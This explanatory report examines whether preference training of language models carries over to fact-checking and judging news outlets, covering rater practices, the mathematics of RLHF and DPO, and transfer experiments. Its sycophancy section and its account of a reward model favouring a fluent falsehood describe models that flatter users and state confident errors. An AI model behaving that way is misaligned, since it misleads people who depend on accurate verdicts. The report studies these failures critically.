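# Does training on human preferences carry over to fact-checking and judging news credibility?

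## What preference training teaches, and what fact-checking and credibility rating require

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Before a company releases one as a chat assistant, it usually puts the model through preference training, in which people compare two or more answers to the same request and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they picked. The main purpose is to make the assistant behave well in conversation, which means being useful, keeping a civil tone and declining to help with harm.

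People now give models trained on human preferences quite different work, such as judging whether a politician's claim is true or how far to trust a news website. The right label in these tasks is often contested, either because informed people disagree about it or because it depends on whose judgement counts as the standard. Whether preference training makes models better or worse at these tasks is a question of transfer, which means a change in performance on a task that the training data did not contain.

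The cleanest experiment would take a model without preference training, train it only for good conduct, and compare its fact-check verdicts or ratings of news outlets before and after. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, so the answer has to come from partial evidence. How useful each piece of evidence is depends on what the training data contain and what fact-checkers and outlet raters do.

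### How a chat model is made

Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped. Both models could produce the fact, and the later training changed how it was presented. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style in this sense, but he rejects the stronger view that everything after the base stage is superficial. He points out that base models can learn to write out long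 chains of reasoning and then score higher on reasoning tests.

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), gives the model example answers to imitate. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later chat models (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Tülu 3 used about a million examples, and other language models wrote most of them.

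In the best-known form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a single score that estimates how much people would like it. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons to train the language model directly, without a separate reward model.

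Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. This suits mathematics and code, where a program can check whether a result is correct or the tests pass. It suits contested labels poorly. A program could compare a model's verdict with a fact-checker's stored verdict, but this takes the fact-checker's judgement as the standard and verifies only that the two verdicts match.

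Training recipes have become more complicated since InstructGPT. Lambert describes 2026 models whose developers train a set of specialist models, more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and then merge their skills into one model. Other language models now do much of the comparing that people used to do, and the balance between human and machine raters in the latest systems is unknown. A test of a finished assistant therefore measures the combined effect of all this training, so we can't tell from a fact-checking score which stage helped or hurt.

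### Conduct training and its raters

The goal of preference training is usually stated in terms that come from the AI company Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned assistant as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details when it needs them. An honest one gives accurate information and is calibrated, so that when it claims 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language and politely refuses to aid dangerous acts, though Askell and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as harmful varies across people and cultures. Conduct training is preference training aimed at this kind of general social behaviour. Preference training can also teach a specialised skill, such as writing better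 summaries.

Honesty is the aim that matters most for fact-checking, but conduct training addresses it least directly. Askell and colleagues called it more objective than helpfulness and harmlessness, and thought some honesty training might not need human input. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) put the programme into practice at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but did not focus explicitly on honesty because they believed other techniques might teach it better.

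Crowdworkers chatted with the model on any subject and compared two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful reply, which gave the researchers examples of what to train against. The researchers left the meanings of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to the workers' intuitions. They collected roughly 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

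When the researchers chose which workers to keep, about 20 prolific workers accounted for some 80% of the data. The researchers selected workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not filter them by how sound their preference judgments were. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, workers and Anthropic researchers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

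Bai and colleagues told the workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts to any great extent. The workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, although a broken link is about the easiest falsehood to catch. One test item, which asked how American presidential elections work, illustrates what a reward model can learn from such data. One answer was an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web; the other was a fluent explanation that put the total number of electors at 270. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win.) The reward model strongly preferred the fluent error. This was the worst case in the test set, and Anthropic researchers had written the bad answer by hand, so it differed from the machine-written text in the training data. Still, in all the confident mistakes in that test, the reward model preferred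 a polished answer to an honest "I don't know".

OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT were about 40 contractors, whom Ouyang and colleagues had screened for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful text. They ranked between four and nine answers at a time and agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, helpfulness took priority in training, and the other two took priority only in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues write that the result reflects the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. About 46% of the requests asked the model to generate text, and only 3.5% were classification, the category that would include labelling a claim as true or false.

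These two projects are old, but they documented their raters in unusual detail. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and found that almost all of those that trained language models on feedback used crowdworkers. Many of the papers aimed for "high-quality" text with little discussion of whether people agree on what that is. Better raters would not remove a further limit. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the winning answer need only be better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong.

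Disagreement between raters mostly disappears before training starts. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the worker reported only the weakest preference, and weighted the rest equally. According to Kirk and colleagues, raters can rarely answer that neither reply is good. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes how standard RLHF then pools everyone's judgements into one reward, even though people may disagree because a text is ambiguous or because their values differ. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) observes that raters also differ in how they weigh accuracy against conciseness, empathy and tone. It cites research in which models were rewarded as much for a decisive choice when raters had split as when they had agreed. Such training seems unlikely to prepare models well for a task whose labels are contested.

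Some of the disagreement may not reflect opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer such questions without holding a view, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority judgement about harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Harm is half of what conduct training teaches, but raters may be steadier when they judge facts.

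### Verdicts on claims and ratings of outlets

A fact-checker takes a single claim, usually one made by a public figure, gathers evidence and publishes a verdict with an explanation. The verdict is usually a rating on a scale. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, uses six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and, for false claims it also considers ridiculous, Pants on Fire. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-step scale, from true through "mixture" to false, as common among fact-checking organisations. The middle ratings cover claims that are partly right and partly wrong, and claims that are accurate but leave out something important.

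Rating an outlet is a different job. NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, has journalists score each site out of 100 on nine criteria. The most heavily weighted is whether the site repeatedly publishes false content. Others cover responsible reporting, corrections, the separation of news from opinion, deceptive headlines, and the disclosure of ownership and advertising. NewsGuard warns readers about sites that score below 60. Media Bias/Fact Check, a smaller independent website, publishes separate ratings for factual reporting, from very low to very high, and for political bias, from left to right. It considers factors such as failed fact-checks, sourcing, loaded wording and the outlet's choice of stories.

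Credibility involves more than truth, since an outlet can print nothing false and still hide who owns it. Srba and colleagues found no single accepted definition of credibility and no standard scale for it, and they distinguish the credibility of a piece of content from that of its source. A model may judge claims well but outlets badly, or the reverse.

Professional raters agree with each other fairly well, but less so in the middle of the scale. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Chloe Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found decent agreement on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much less on ambiguous statements. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they generally correlated highly. A high correlation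 means that the raters put sites in a similar order, but they can still draw the line between acceptable and unreliable in different places.

A preference rater sees two replies and picks one, mostly by intuition and from what is on the screen. A fact-checker has to place one claim on a fixed scale, using evidence from outside the text. An outlet rater applies written criteria to a publisher's record over months. For conduct training to carry over to these tasks, it has to transfer to both a different topic and a different form of judgement.

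### From settled fact to value judgement

Fact-checking is only partly subjective, so it helps to arrange the tasks along a range from measurement to opinion.

Claims that a record settles, such as a vote count or the year a law passed, are near the factual end, as is whether a website names its owner. Causal claims are further along. Whether a policy created jobs has an answer in principle, but finding it takes data, a method and some judgement about what would have happened without the policy. Judging how misleading an accurate statement is falls further along still, because the fact-checker has to guess what listeners will take from it and decide which omissions matter. "Does this outlet present information responsibly?" is a roughly similar question. Ratings of political bias are nearer the value end, since left and right are defined relative to a centre, and Media Bias/Fact Check takes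 its centre from American politics. Pure value judgements, such as whether a tax is fair, are at the far end, and fact-checkers generally leave them alone.

When two people disagree about a vote count, at least one of them is wrong, but they may disagree about whether an omission is serious without either being wrong. Fact-check verdicts and outlet ratings fall between the factual questions in general knowledge benchmarks and the moral questions in opinion surveys, so results from either kind of test apply to them only in part.

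### Five things that success could mean

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles that raters can have in training. They may apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what their community thinks. Or, as a representative sample of the population, they may have the authority to decide how a system should behave. Coyne argues that agreement among raters is a good sign when there is a fact to find, but that there is no reason to expect it from people whose job is to represent a divided public. He is writing about training data, but the question of which role raters have also arises when someone scores a model's verdicts, because the score depends on the reference standard, the judgement that counts as the right answer.

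Suppose a governor says, "My tax cut created 50,000 jobs." The state did gain 50,000 jobs in the two years after the cut, but neighbouring states that didn't change their taxes grew almost as fast. Fact-checkers rate the claim half true. A survey asks residents to choose one of three labels for the claim, and two models, A and B, each assign a probability to every label.

| | True | Half true | False |
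|---|---|---|---|
| Residents in the survey | 46% | 14% | 40% |
| Model A | 3% | 95% | 2% |
| Model B | 45% | 16% | 39% |

If success means agreement with experts, A is right and B, whose most likely label is "true", is wrong. If it means agreement with the public, B is right and A is wrong, because "true" is the residents' most common answer. A newsroom would have little use for the second measure, but it might matter a good deal to a platform that wants its users to accept its labels.

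Neither comparison uses the whole survey. A model can also be judged on how closely it reproduces the spread of opinion, including the 40% who think the governor is simply wrong. One measure adds up the gaps between the model's percentages and the residents' and halves the total. By that measure, B is off by 2 percentage points and A by 81.

Measuring calibration requires many claims, since a single verdict is either right or wrong. If A gives its chosen label about 95% on each of 100 claims and fact-checkers agree with 70 of those labels, A is overconfident by about 25 points, even though it was right about the governor. B was wrong about the governor, but it is well calibrated if it gives its top label about 45% on each of 100 claims and fact-checkers agree with 45 of those labels. B's 45% could mean either a 45% chance that the claim is true or a prediction that 45% of people would call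 it true. These are different quantities, so one percentage can't generally represent both.

Testing whether a model treats political sides evenly requires a matching claim from the other side. Suppose a governor from the opposing party says, "My minimum-wage rise created 50,000 jobs," with the same job figures and the same growth next door. A again answers "half true", which is even-handed. B fails because it moves to 25% true and 60% false, although residents split much as they did before. Matched pairs are a better test than average scores for each party, because one party's politicians may have made more false claims in the sample. However, a model could still pass by answering "half true" to everything.

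Preference training could plausibly improve one of these results while worsening another. For example, a model might learn something like politeness and call every heated political claim half true. It would then treat the parties more evenly but agree less often with fact-checkers, who call some heated claims false.

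## What the theory of preference learning predicts for contested labels

Conduct training contains few fact-checks, so its effect on them depends on how training a model to favour certain answers in conversation changes its answers elsewhere. The core mathematics of preference training is fairly simple, and we can use it to work out what happens to a split verdict, a minority reading or a user's mistaken belief. The results are exact only for idealised training, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it.

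### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that people pick the higher-scoring answer more often the further ahead it is. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it in this form, with slightly different symbols:

P(a beats b | x) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))]

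Here x is the request, a and b are two answers to it, and r(x, a) is the score, or reward, of answer a. The function exp(r) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers a to b. This probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so equal rewards give 50%. A gap of about 0.41 gives 60%, because exp(0.41) is about 1.5, and odds of 1.5 to 1 are the same as 60 to 40.

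Nobody can observe these rewards, so the developer estimates them by finding the reward model with the lowest loss on the raters' choices:

Reward-model loss = −average of log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

The average covers all the comparisons in the data, where a is now the answer the rater picked and b is the other one. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) turns a reward gap into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm. Confident wrong predictions add a lot to the loss. If 60 of 100 raters prefer one verdict, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41, where it is 0.67. A gap of 4, equivalent to predicting that 98% will agree, raises it to 1.62 because of the 40 dissenters. So a reward model trained on every rater's vote preserves the split between raters.

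The split gets lost in the next stage, where the developer trains the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this expression, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to request x, and π₀ is the same probability for the reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the model's answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀ and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets the price of moving. The best possible π has a known form:

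π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the factor grows faster when β is smaller. An answer that the reference model never gives still has zero probability after training, however much people would have liked it.

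DPO reaches the same optimum by a shortcut. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward through the two models, r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Since Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same request, the Z terms cancel. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

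DPO loss = −average of log σ( β log[π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] − β log[π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)] )

Each bracket compares the model's current probability of giving an answer with the reference model's. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that the reward implied by DPO is poorly calibrated for answers the reference model rarely gives. Apart from this, the arithmetic below applies to both DPO and RLHF.

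### What happens to a 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the verdict "true" for some claim, 40% prefer "false", and the reference model gives each verdict half the time. The reward gap is log 1.5. Dividing it by β and taking the exponential gives the trained model's odds of "true" over "false", which are 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the model outputs "true" about 98% of the time. With β at 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the model reproduces the raters' 60/40 split.

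The model's answers change the most on close calls. This table shows the share of answers in which the trained model would give the majority verdict, if training again starts from an indifferent reference model.

| Raters who prefer the majority verdict | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

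Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarising forum posts, so the right-hand columns use realistic settings for DPO. The figures in them are not forecasts, because real training only approximates the optimum, and in RLHF the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, which a developer can change.

Setting β to 1 does not always restore the raters' split, either. If the reference model answered "true" only 25% of the time, a β of 1 would raise that to 33%, and a β of 0.1 would raise it to 95%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a different penalty, meant to make the model's answers match the reward model's probabilities whatever the starting point. The paper proposes this only for requests that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion. With no penalty, the ideal model gives the majority's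 answer every time, an outcome known as preference collapse. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, this most harms groups with little presence in the preference data.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that standard DPO treats a 3-to-2 vote exactly like a 5-to-0 vote. If the data record only the winner of each vote, no finite reward gap minimises the loss. The ideal model then gives the majority verdict every time at any β, and only the limits of real training prevent this. According to Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) in *Beyond the Binary*, conventional datasets have a single rater per pair. The reward model can then reflect a 60/40 split in opinion only if other raters made the opposite choice on similar pairs and the model generalises across those pairs.

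### Pooling raters who read a claim differently

Raters can also disagree because they understand a claim differently. For example, when a governor says his tax cut created 50,000 jobs, some people take him to mean that the jobs came after the cut, and others that the cut caused them. A rater's reading affects the verdict, but the reward model's input contains only the claim and the answers.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a rater but is missing from the reward model's input, such as income, political party or even the day of the week. They proved that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

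Suppose 60% of raters take a statement to be about timing and rank the verdicts "true", "half true", "false". The other 40% take it to be about cause and rank them "half true", "false", "true". If each verdict's score is the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, "true" scores 60%, since 60% prefer it to each of the others. "Half true" scores 70%, because 40% prefer it to "true" and 100% prefer it to "false". "False" scores 20%. "Half true" therefore gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers "true" to either alternative. If we fit a Bradley-Terry model to these preferences and train from a reference model that gives each verdict equal probability, with β at 0.1, the trained model answers "half true" about 95% of the time.

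A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head-to-head. The Borda count does not always pick it, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure among the defects that RLHF inherits. The review also reports the objection that RLHF differs from voting because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endlessly many answers. This objection has less force for a fact-checker's rating scale, which has five or six options.

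In this example the minority got its verdict because the majority found it acceptable. With only two possible verdicts, the minority loses, however much it has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. The majority gains slightly, and the poorer students lose information they need to pay for college. Comparisons show which answer a person prefers but not by how much, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. This is a serious problem for advice but may matter less for fact-checking, since people who feel strongly about a claim are not necessarily right about it.

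Borda counts also reward tactical voting. If the 60% who favour "true" insincerely ranked "half true" last, its score would drop from 70% to 40% and "true" would win. Raters who are paid to compare chatbot replies have little reason to do this, but partisans who rate political claims might.

Some disagreement is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the hidden differences act like random noise of the same kind on every answer. Tired or distracted raters may produce this kind of noise. Raters who split along party lines on political claims don't, because their differences raise the ratings of some verdicts and lower those of others.

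Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. On Anthropic's conduct data, the visible text explained about 53% of the variation in estimated scores when helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were pooled, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The lower pooled figure revealed that raters were applying two different standards, even though the model was given no labels identifying them. A single score can't distinguish a contested answer from a mediocre one, but a reward model of this kind could in principle flag claims on which readers disagree.

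### When training increases agreement with the user

Users often reveal their opinion when they ask for a fact-check. For example, "The tax cut created 50,000 jobs, didn't it?" shows that the user hopes the answer is yes. Sycophancy is agreement with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which preference training makes it more common.

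They start from a request in which the user holds a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. Training multiplies every answer's probability by exp(r / β), so agreement grows if the agreeing answers have the larger multiplier on average. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the β used here.) The exact change is

Change in agreement rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

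where p is the share of the reference model's answers that agree with the user, m₁ is the average multiplier among agreeing answers, m₀ is the average among correcting answers, and Z is the same normalising number as before.

Under light training, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on whether answers that agree with the user have a higher average reward than those that don't. Under heavy training, the exponential gives most of the weight to the few highest-scoring answers, so a handful of very persuasive agreeing answers can increase sycophancy even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

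The reward gap comes from how raters judge pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. For each pair, Shapira and colleagues convert the raters' preference into log-odds, which are positive when most raters favour agreement, and then average the log-odds across pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters well, a positive average means that agreement gets a higher average reward. If it describes them badly, that conclusion holds only when the average is large enough to outweigh the model's errors.

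Training may not increase sycophancy even if most raters favour the agreeing answer on most pairs. Suppose raters favour the agreeing answer 60 to 40 on nine pairs out of ten, but on the tenth the agreeing answer is so bad that 99% prefer the correction. The log-odds in favour of the agreeing answer are 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is slightly below zero, and light training on these comparisons would reduce sycophancy.

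Because of the factor p(1 − p), the effect of training depends on the model's initial confidence. If raters favour agreement by 55 to 45 on every pair and β is 0.1, a reference model that agrees with the false belief 30% of the time ends up agreeing 76% of the time, while one that agrees 1% of the time ends up at 7%. On this account, the risk is greatest for claims the model is unsure about, which probably include many of the recent or obscure claims that people want checked.

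Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's misconception. They conjecture, but did not test, that the problem is worse when the person who writes a request also judges the replies, as in the Anthropic project of Bai and colleagues.

The researchers tested whether real reward models have the gap. They took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several answers per question from an ordinary instruction-trained model and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more answers, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on questions where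 agreeing answers had the higher average score, and less often on the others. The direction of these changes matched the theory, which also implies that light preference training should *reduce* sycophancy on most of these questions.

Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for answers that agree with the user by just enough to cancel the effect. This requires detecting agreement reliably, which is hard when the user only implies a view or the model hedges.

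### Which role suits a fact-check

Whether 98% confidence is a mistake in the 60/40 example depends on what the votes mean. Suppose they are evidence about a fact, and each rater is independently right 60% of the time. Each vote then multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by 1.5. If 30 raters say "true" and 20 say "false", the ten-vote lead gives odds of 1.5 to the 10th power, which justifies 98% confidence. A 3-to-2 vote is also a 60/40 split, but its one-vote lead justifies only 60% confidence. If the votes are instead used to estimate what share of the public would call the claim true, the best estimate is 60% in both cases. Preference training with β at 0.1 gives 98% in all these cases, because its formula uses only the proportions.

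Coyne's three roles for raters (extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence and exercising authority) help to classify these cases. For factual accuracy, he recommends the evidence role, with raters chosen for expertise, and thinks a yes-or-no label will usually be enough. For community standards, he wants a representative pool and insists on keeping the percentages of raters who gave each answer. He thinks extension suits matters of style, since companies are entitled to decide how their products sound.

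His treatment of political controversy is more surprising. He asks whether an assistant should state who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. He acknowledges that there is a fact about who won, but he assigns the question to the authority role because a policy of refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. This makes most sense if we separate the content of a verdict from the decision to issue one. The public can't decide who won, but it may have a claim to decide whether assistants should rule on campaign statements.

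A single fact-check can involve all three roles. Checking the governor's job figures requires evidence, so raters need access to the employment records. Working out what listeners took him to mean requires evidence about the audience, so a survey of ordinary people would be better than a panel of economists. Choosing between "half true" and "mostly false" is extension, because raters apply a fact-checking organisation's own definitions. Outlet ratings are mostly extension too, since NewsGuard's journalists apply the company's own criteria. Coyne recommends splitting such judgements into separate dimensions, each with its own raters and method of combining their answers.

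Coyne classes the raters' role in OpenAI's InstructGPT project as extension and in Anthropic's project as evidence, though he finds features in both that fit another role. Neither project chose its raters for their knowledge of public affairs. Coyne argues for consulting raters on facts because designers have no advantage over them, but a rater who hasn't seen a state's employment figures has no advantage over anyone in judging a claim about them. If raters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

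The roles also help in choosing between remedies for lost disagreement. Huang and colleagues estimate how reliable each rater is, infer a "true" preference for each pair and give contested pairs less weight. This is sensible when the question has an answer and some raters know it. When people divide over values, the same procedure may treat a dissenting minority as unreliable. The correction is also mild, because their formula gives even an evenly split pair at least half the weight of a unanimous one. Padmakumar and colleagues instead try to predict what fraction of users would prefer each answer. Their reward model must score two answers far apart when opinion is unanimous, but can score them close together when opinion is split. That suits questions about the audience, although their estimates of disagreement come from another language model rather than from more people.

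All of this assumes that the raters had a view to report. Ghafouri and colleagues found one rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, though the requests differed only in wording. When the same person rated equivalent requests, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. If 20% of raters firmly believe a claim and the other 80% toss a coin, the result is a 60/40 split, which training turns into the same 98%.

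Ghafouri and colleagues argue against relying on statistical models of raters to absorb such noise, because the errors don't cancel. The less consistent raters also judged content to be less harmful. The researchers accept that raters probably have real preferences when one answer is clearly better. For fact-checks, that would cover a claim that plainly contradicts a familiar record. Someone judging an unfamiliar claim about a foreign budget may well be guessing, but we can't estimate from this study how often that happens, because its ratings measured harm and satisfaction with chatbot replies.

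### Predictions for claims and outlets

The formula for sycophancy works for any feature of an answer, so it can also predict how conduct training changes the share of answers that give the verdict "half true". If those answers earn the same rewards as the others, their share stays the same. We should expect this when raters reward only tone and every verdict can be given in the same tone. If "half true" sounds a little fairer to everyone and earns 0.1 more reward, which corresponds to a preference of only 52.5%, training with β at 0.1 raises its share from 50% to 73%. We need experiments to find out whether a model trained on ordinary conversation carries such a shift over to news claims, because the formula's reward and penalty for straying both apply to the training requests.

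Theory predicts a benefit when the model already has the relevant knowledge but uses it inconsistently, and raters can recognise the right answer. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half its answers. If raters split 60/40 on each of 100 claims, the majority is right on 80 of them, and the reference model gives each verdict half the time, then training with β at 0.1 raises accuracy from 50% to about 79%.

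Other measures get worse on the same 100 claims. The model now gives its favoured verdict 98% of the time, but that verdict is right on only 80% of the claims, so the model is overconfident by 18 points. The gap between its split of verdicts and the raters' grows from 10 points to 38. If the majority had been right on 40 claims, accuracy would have dropped to 40%. Experiments should therefore find gains on facts that raters know and losses on misconceptions they share.

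The sycophancy result is easy to test by presenting the same claim with no opinion attached, with a user who believes it, and with a user who rejects it. If raters favour agreement, verdicts should shift from the no-opinion baseline towards the user's view in both cases, and shift most on claims where the model's verdicts were inconsistent before preference training. Agreeing with the user raises accuracy when the user is right, so a test that includes only mistaken users will overstate the harm.

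After preference training, a model that has learned to favour particular scores should vary less when it rates the same news website repeatedly. This reduction in random variation could raise its correlation with expert ratings even if it has learned nothing about the websites. Averaging many ratings from the model before preference training should give much the same improvement, so an experiment that includes this comparison could help show whether training improved the model's judgement or only made its ratings more consistent.

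## Experiments on whether preference training carries over to new tasks

The theory covers the kinds of request a model was trained on. To find out whether the effects extend to other requests, researchers train a model on one set of data and test it on out-of-distribution data, which differ in topic, format or task. No published experiment trains a model on conversation and tests it on fact-checking. Some experiments change only the subject matter, while others come closer by measuring factual accuracy, the ability to reject popular misconceptions, or the probability a model assigns to an event.

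### The same task on different text

In an early test, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT with RLHF on the original Llama 7B, a small base model from Meta. (They are a different team from the Kirk and colleagues who reviewed 95 papers on feedback.) For summarisation, they trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For general requests, they tested existing models on requests from other collections and on ones with several steps. They used GPT-4 instead of human raters to compare each answer with a reference answer. RLHF beat SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar material, and its advantage in carrying over was clearest when the new material differed most from the training data.

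RLHF also made the answers more alike. Kirk and colleagues had each model answer 500 requests 16 times and measured how much the 16 answers differed in wording, meaning and logical content. The RLHF models' answers varied substantially less than the SFT models' answers, and on some measures even their answers to different requests were more alike. This matters for contested labels because one way to estimate how divided people are is to measure how much a model's verdicts vary over repeated attempts. The theory predicts this loss of variety, but tests on summaries can't show whether a model's verdicts become less varied along with its wording.

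Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, used the same move from Reddit to news to compare five of the many methods now available. Two of them, PPO and GRPO, use reinforcement learning. PPO is the algorithm used in classic RLHF, and GRPO scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same request. The other three, DPO, KTO and ORPO, learn directly from stored answers. KTO needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer, and ORPO combines imitation of the preferred answer with a penalty on the rejected one.

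The judge was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The win rate is the percentage of cases in which it preferred the model's summary to the human-written one. These are the win rates for Llama 3.1 8B when all the training data came from Reddit:

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45% | 16% |
| SFT only | 60% | 36% |
| SFT, then DPO | 85% | 38% |
| SFT, then KTO | 81% | 51% |
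| SFT, then ORPO | 61% | 35% |
| SFT, then PPO | 44% | 60% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 63% | 59% |

DPO added about 26 points to the SFT model's win rate on Reddit but only 2 on news. PPO and GRPO added more than 20 points on news. Karouzos and colleagues think the methods that learn from stored answers overfitted to features specific to the Reddit data. They measure transfer mainly by the gap between the Reddit and news win rates, which can be misleading. PPO's gap looks excellent partly because its Reddit summaries were worse than those from SFT alone.

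The advantage of reinforcement learning mostly disappeared on a second model, the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 7B. On news, PPO reached 42% and GRPO 43%, compared with 40% for DPO and 39% for the base model. ORPO, which had the lowest news score of the five on Llama, did best with 54%. On Llama, DPO's win rate on news rose from 38% to 58%, about level with PPO and GRPO, when it was applied directly to the base model without SFT.

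Some exposure to news mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries, without preference training, gave Llama a news win rate of 57%. The researchers then had a larger chat model write news summaries and trained the smaller models to prefer these to the human-written ones. Llama's win rate rose to around 80% with every method except PPO, which reached 61%. In a follow-up with SFT and the three stored-answer methods, a tenth of the data worked almost as well. However, the summaries from the stored-answer methods lost nearly all their variety in meaning.

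This result is partly circular. The training taught the models to prefer a language model's summaries to human ones, and the test measured how often another language model shared that preference. Applying the same method to fact-checks would teach a small model to copy a large model's verdicts, including the wrong ones.

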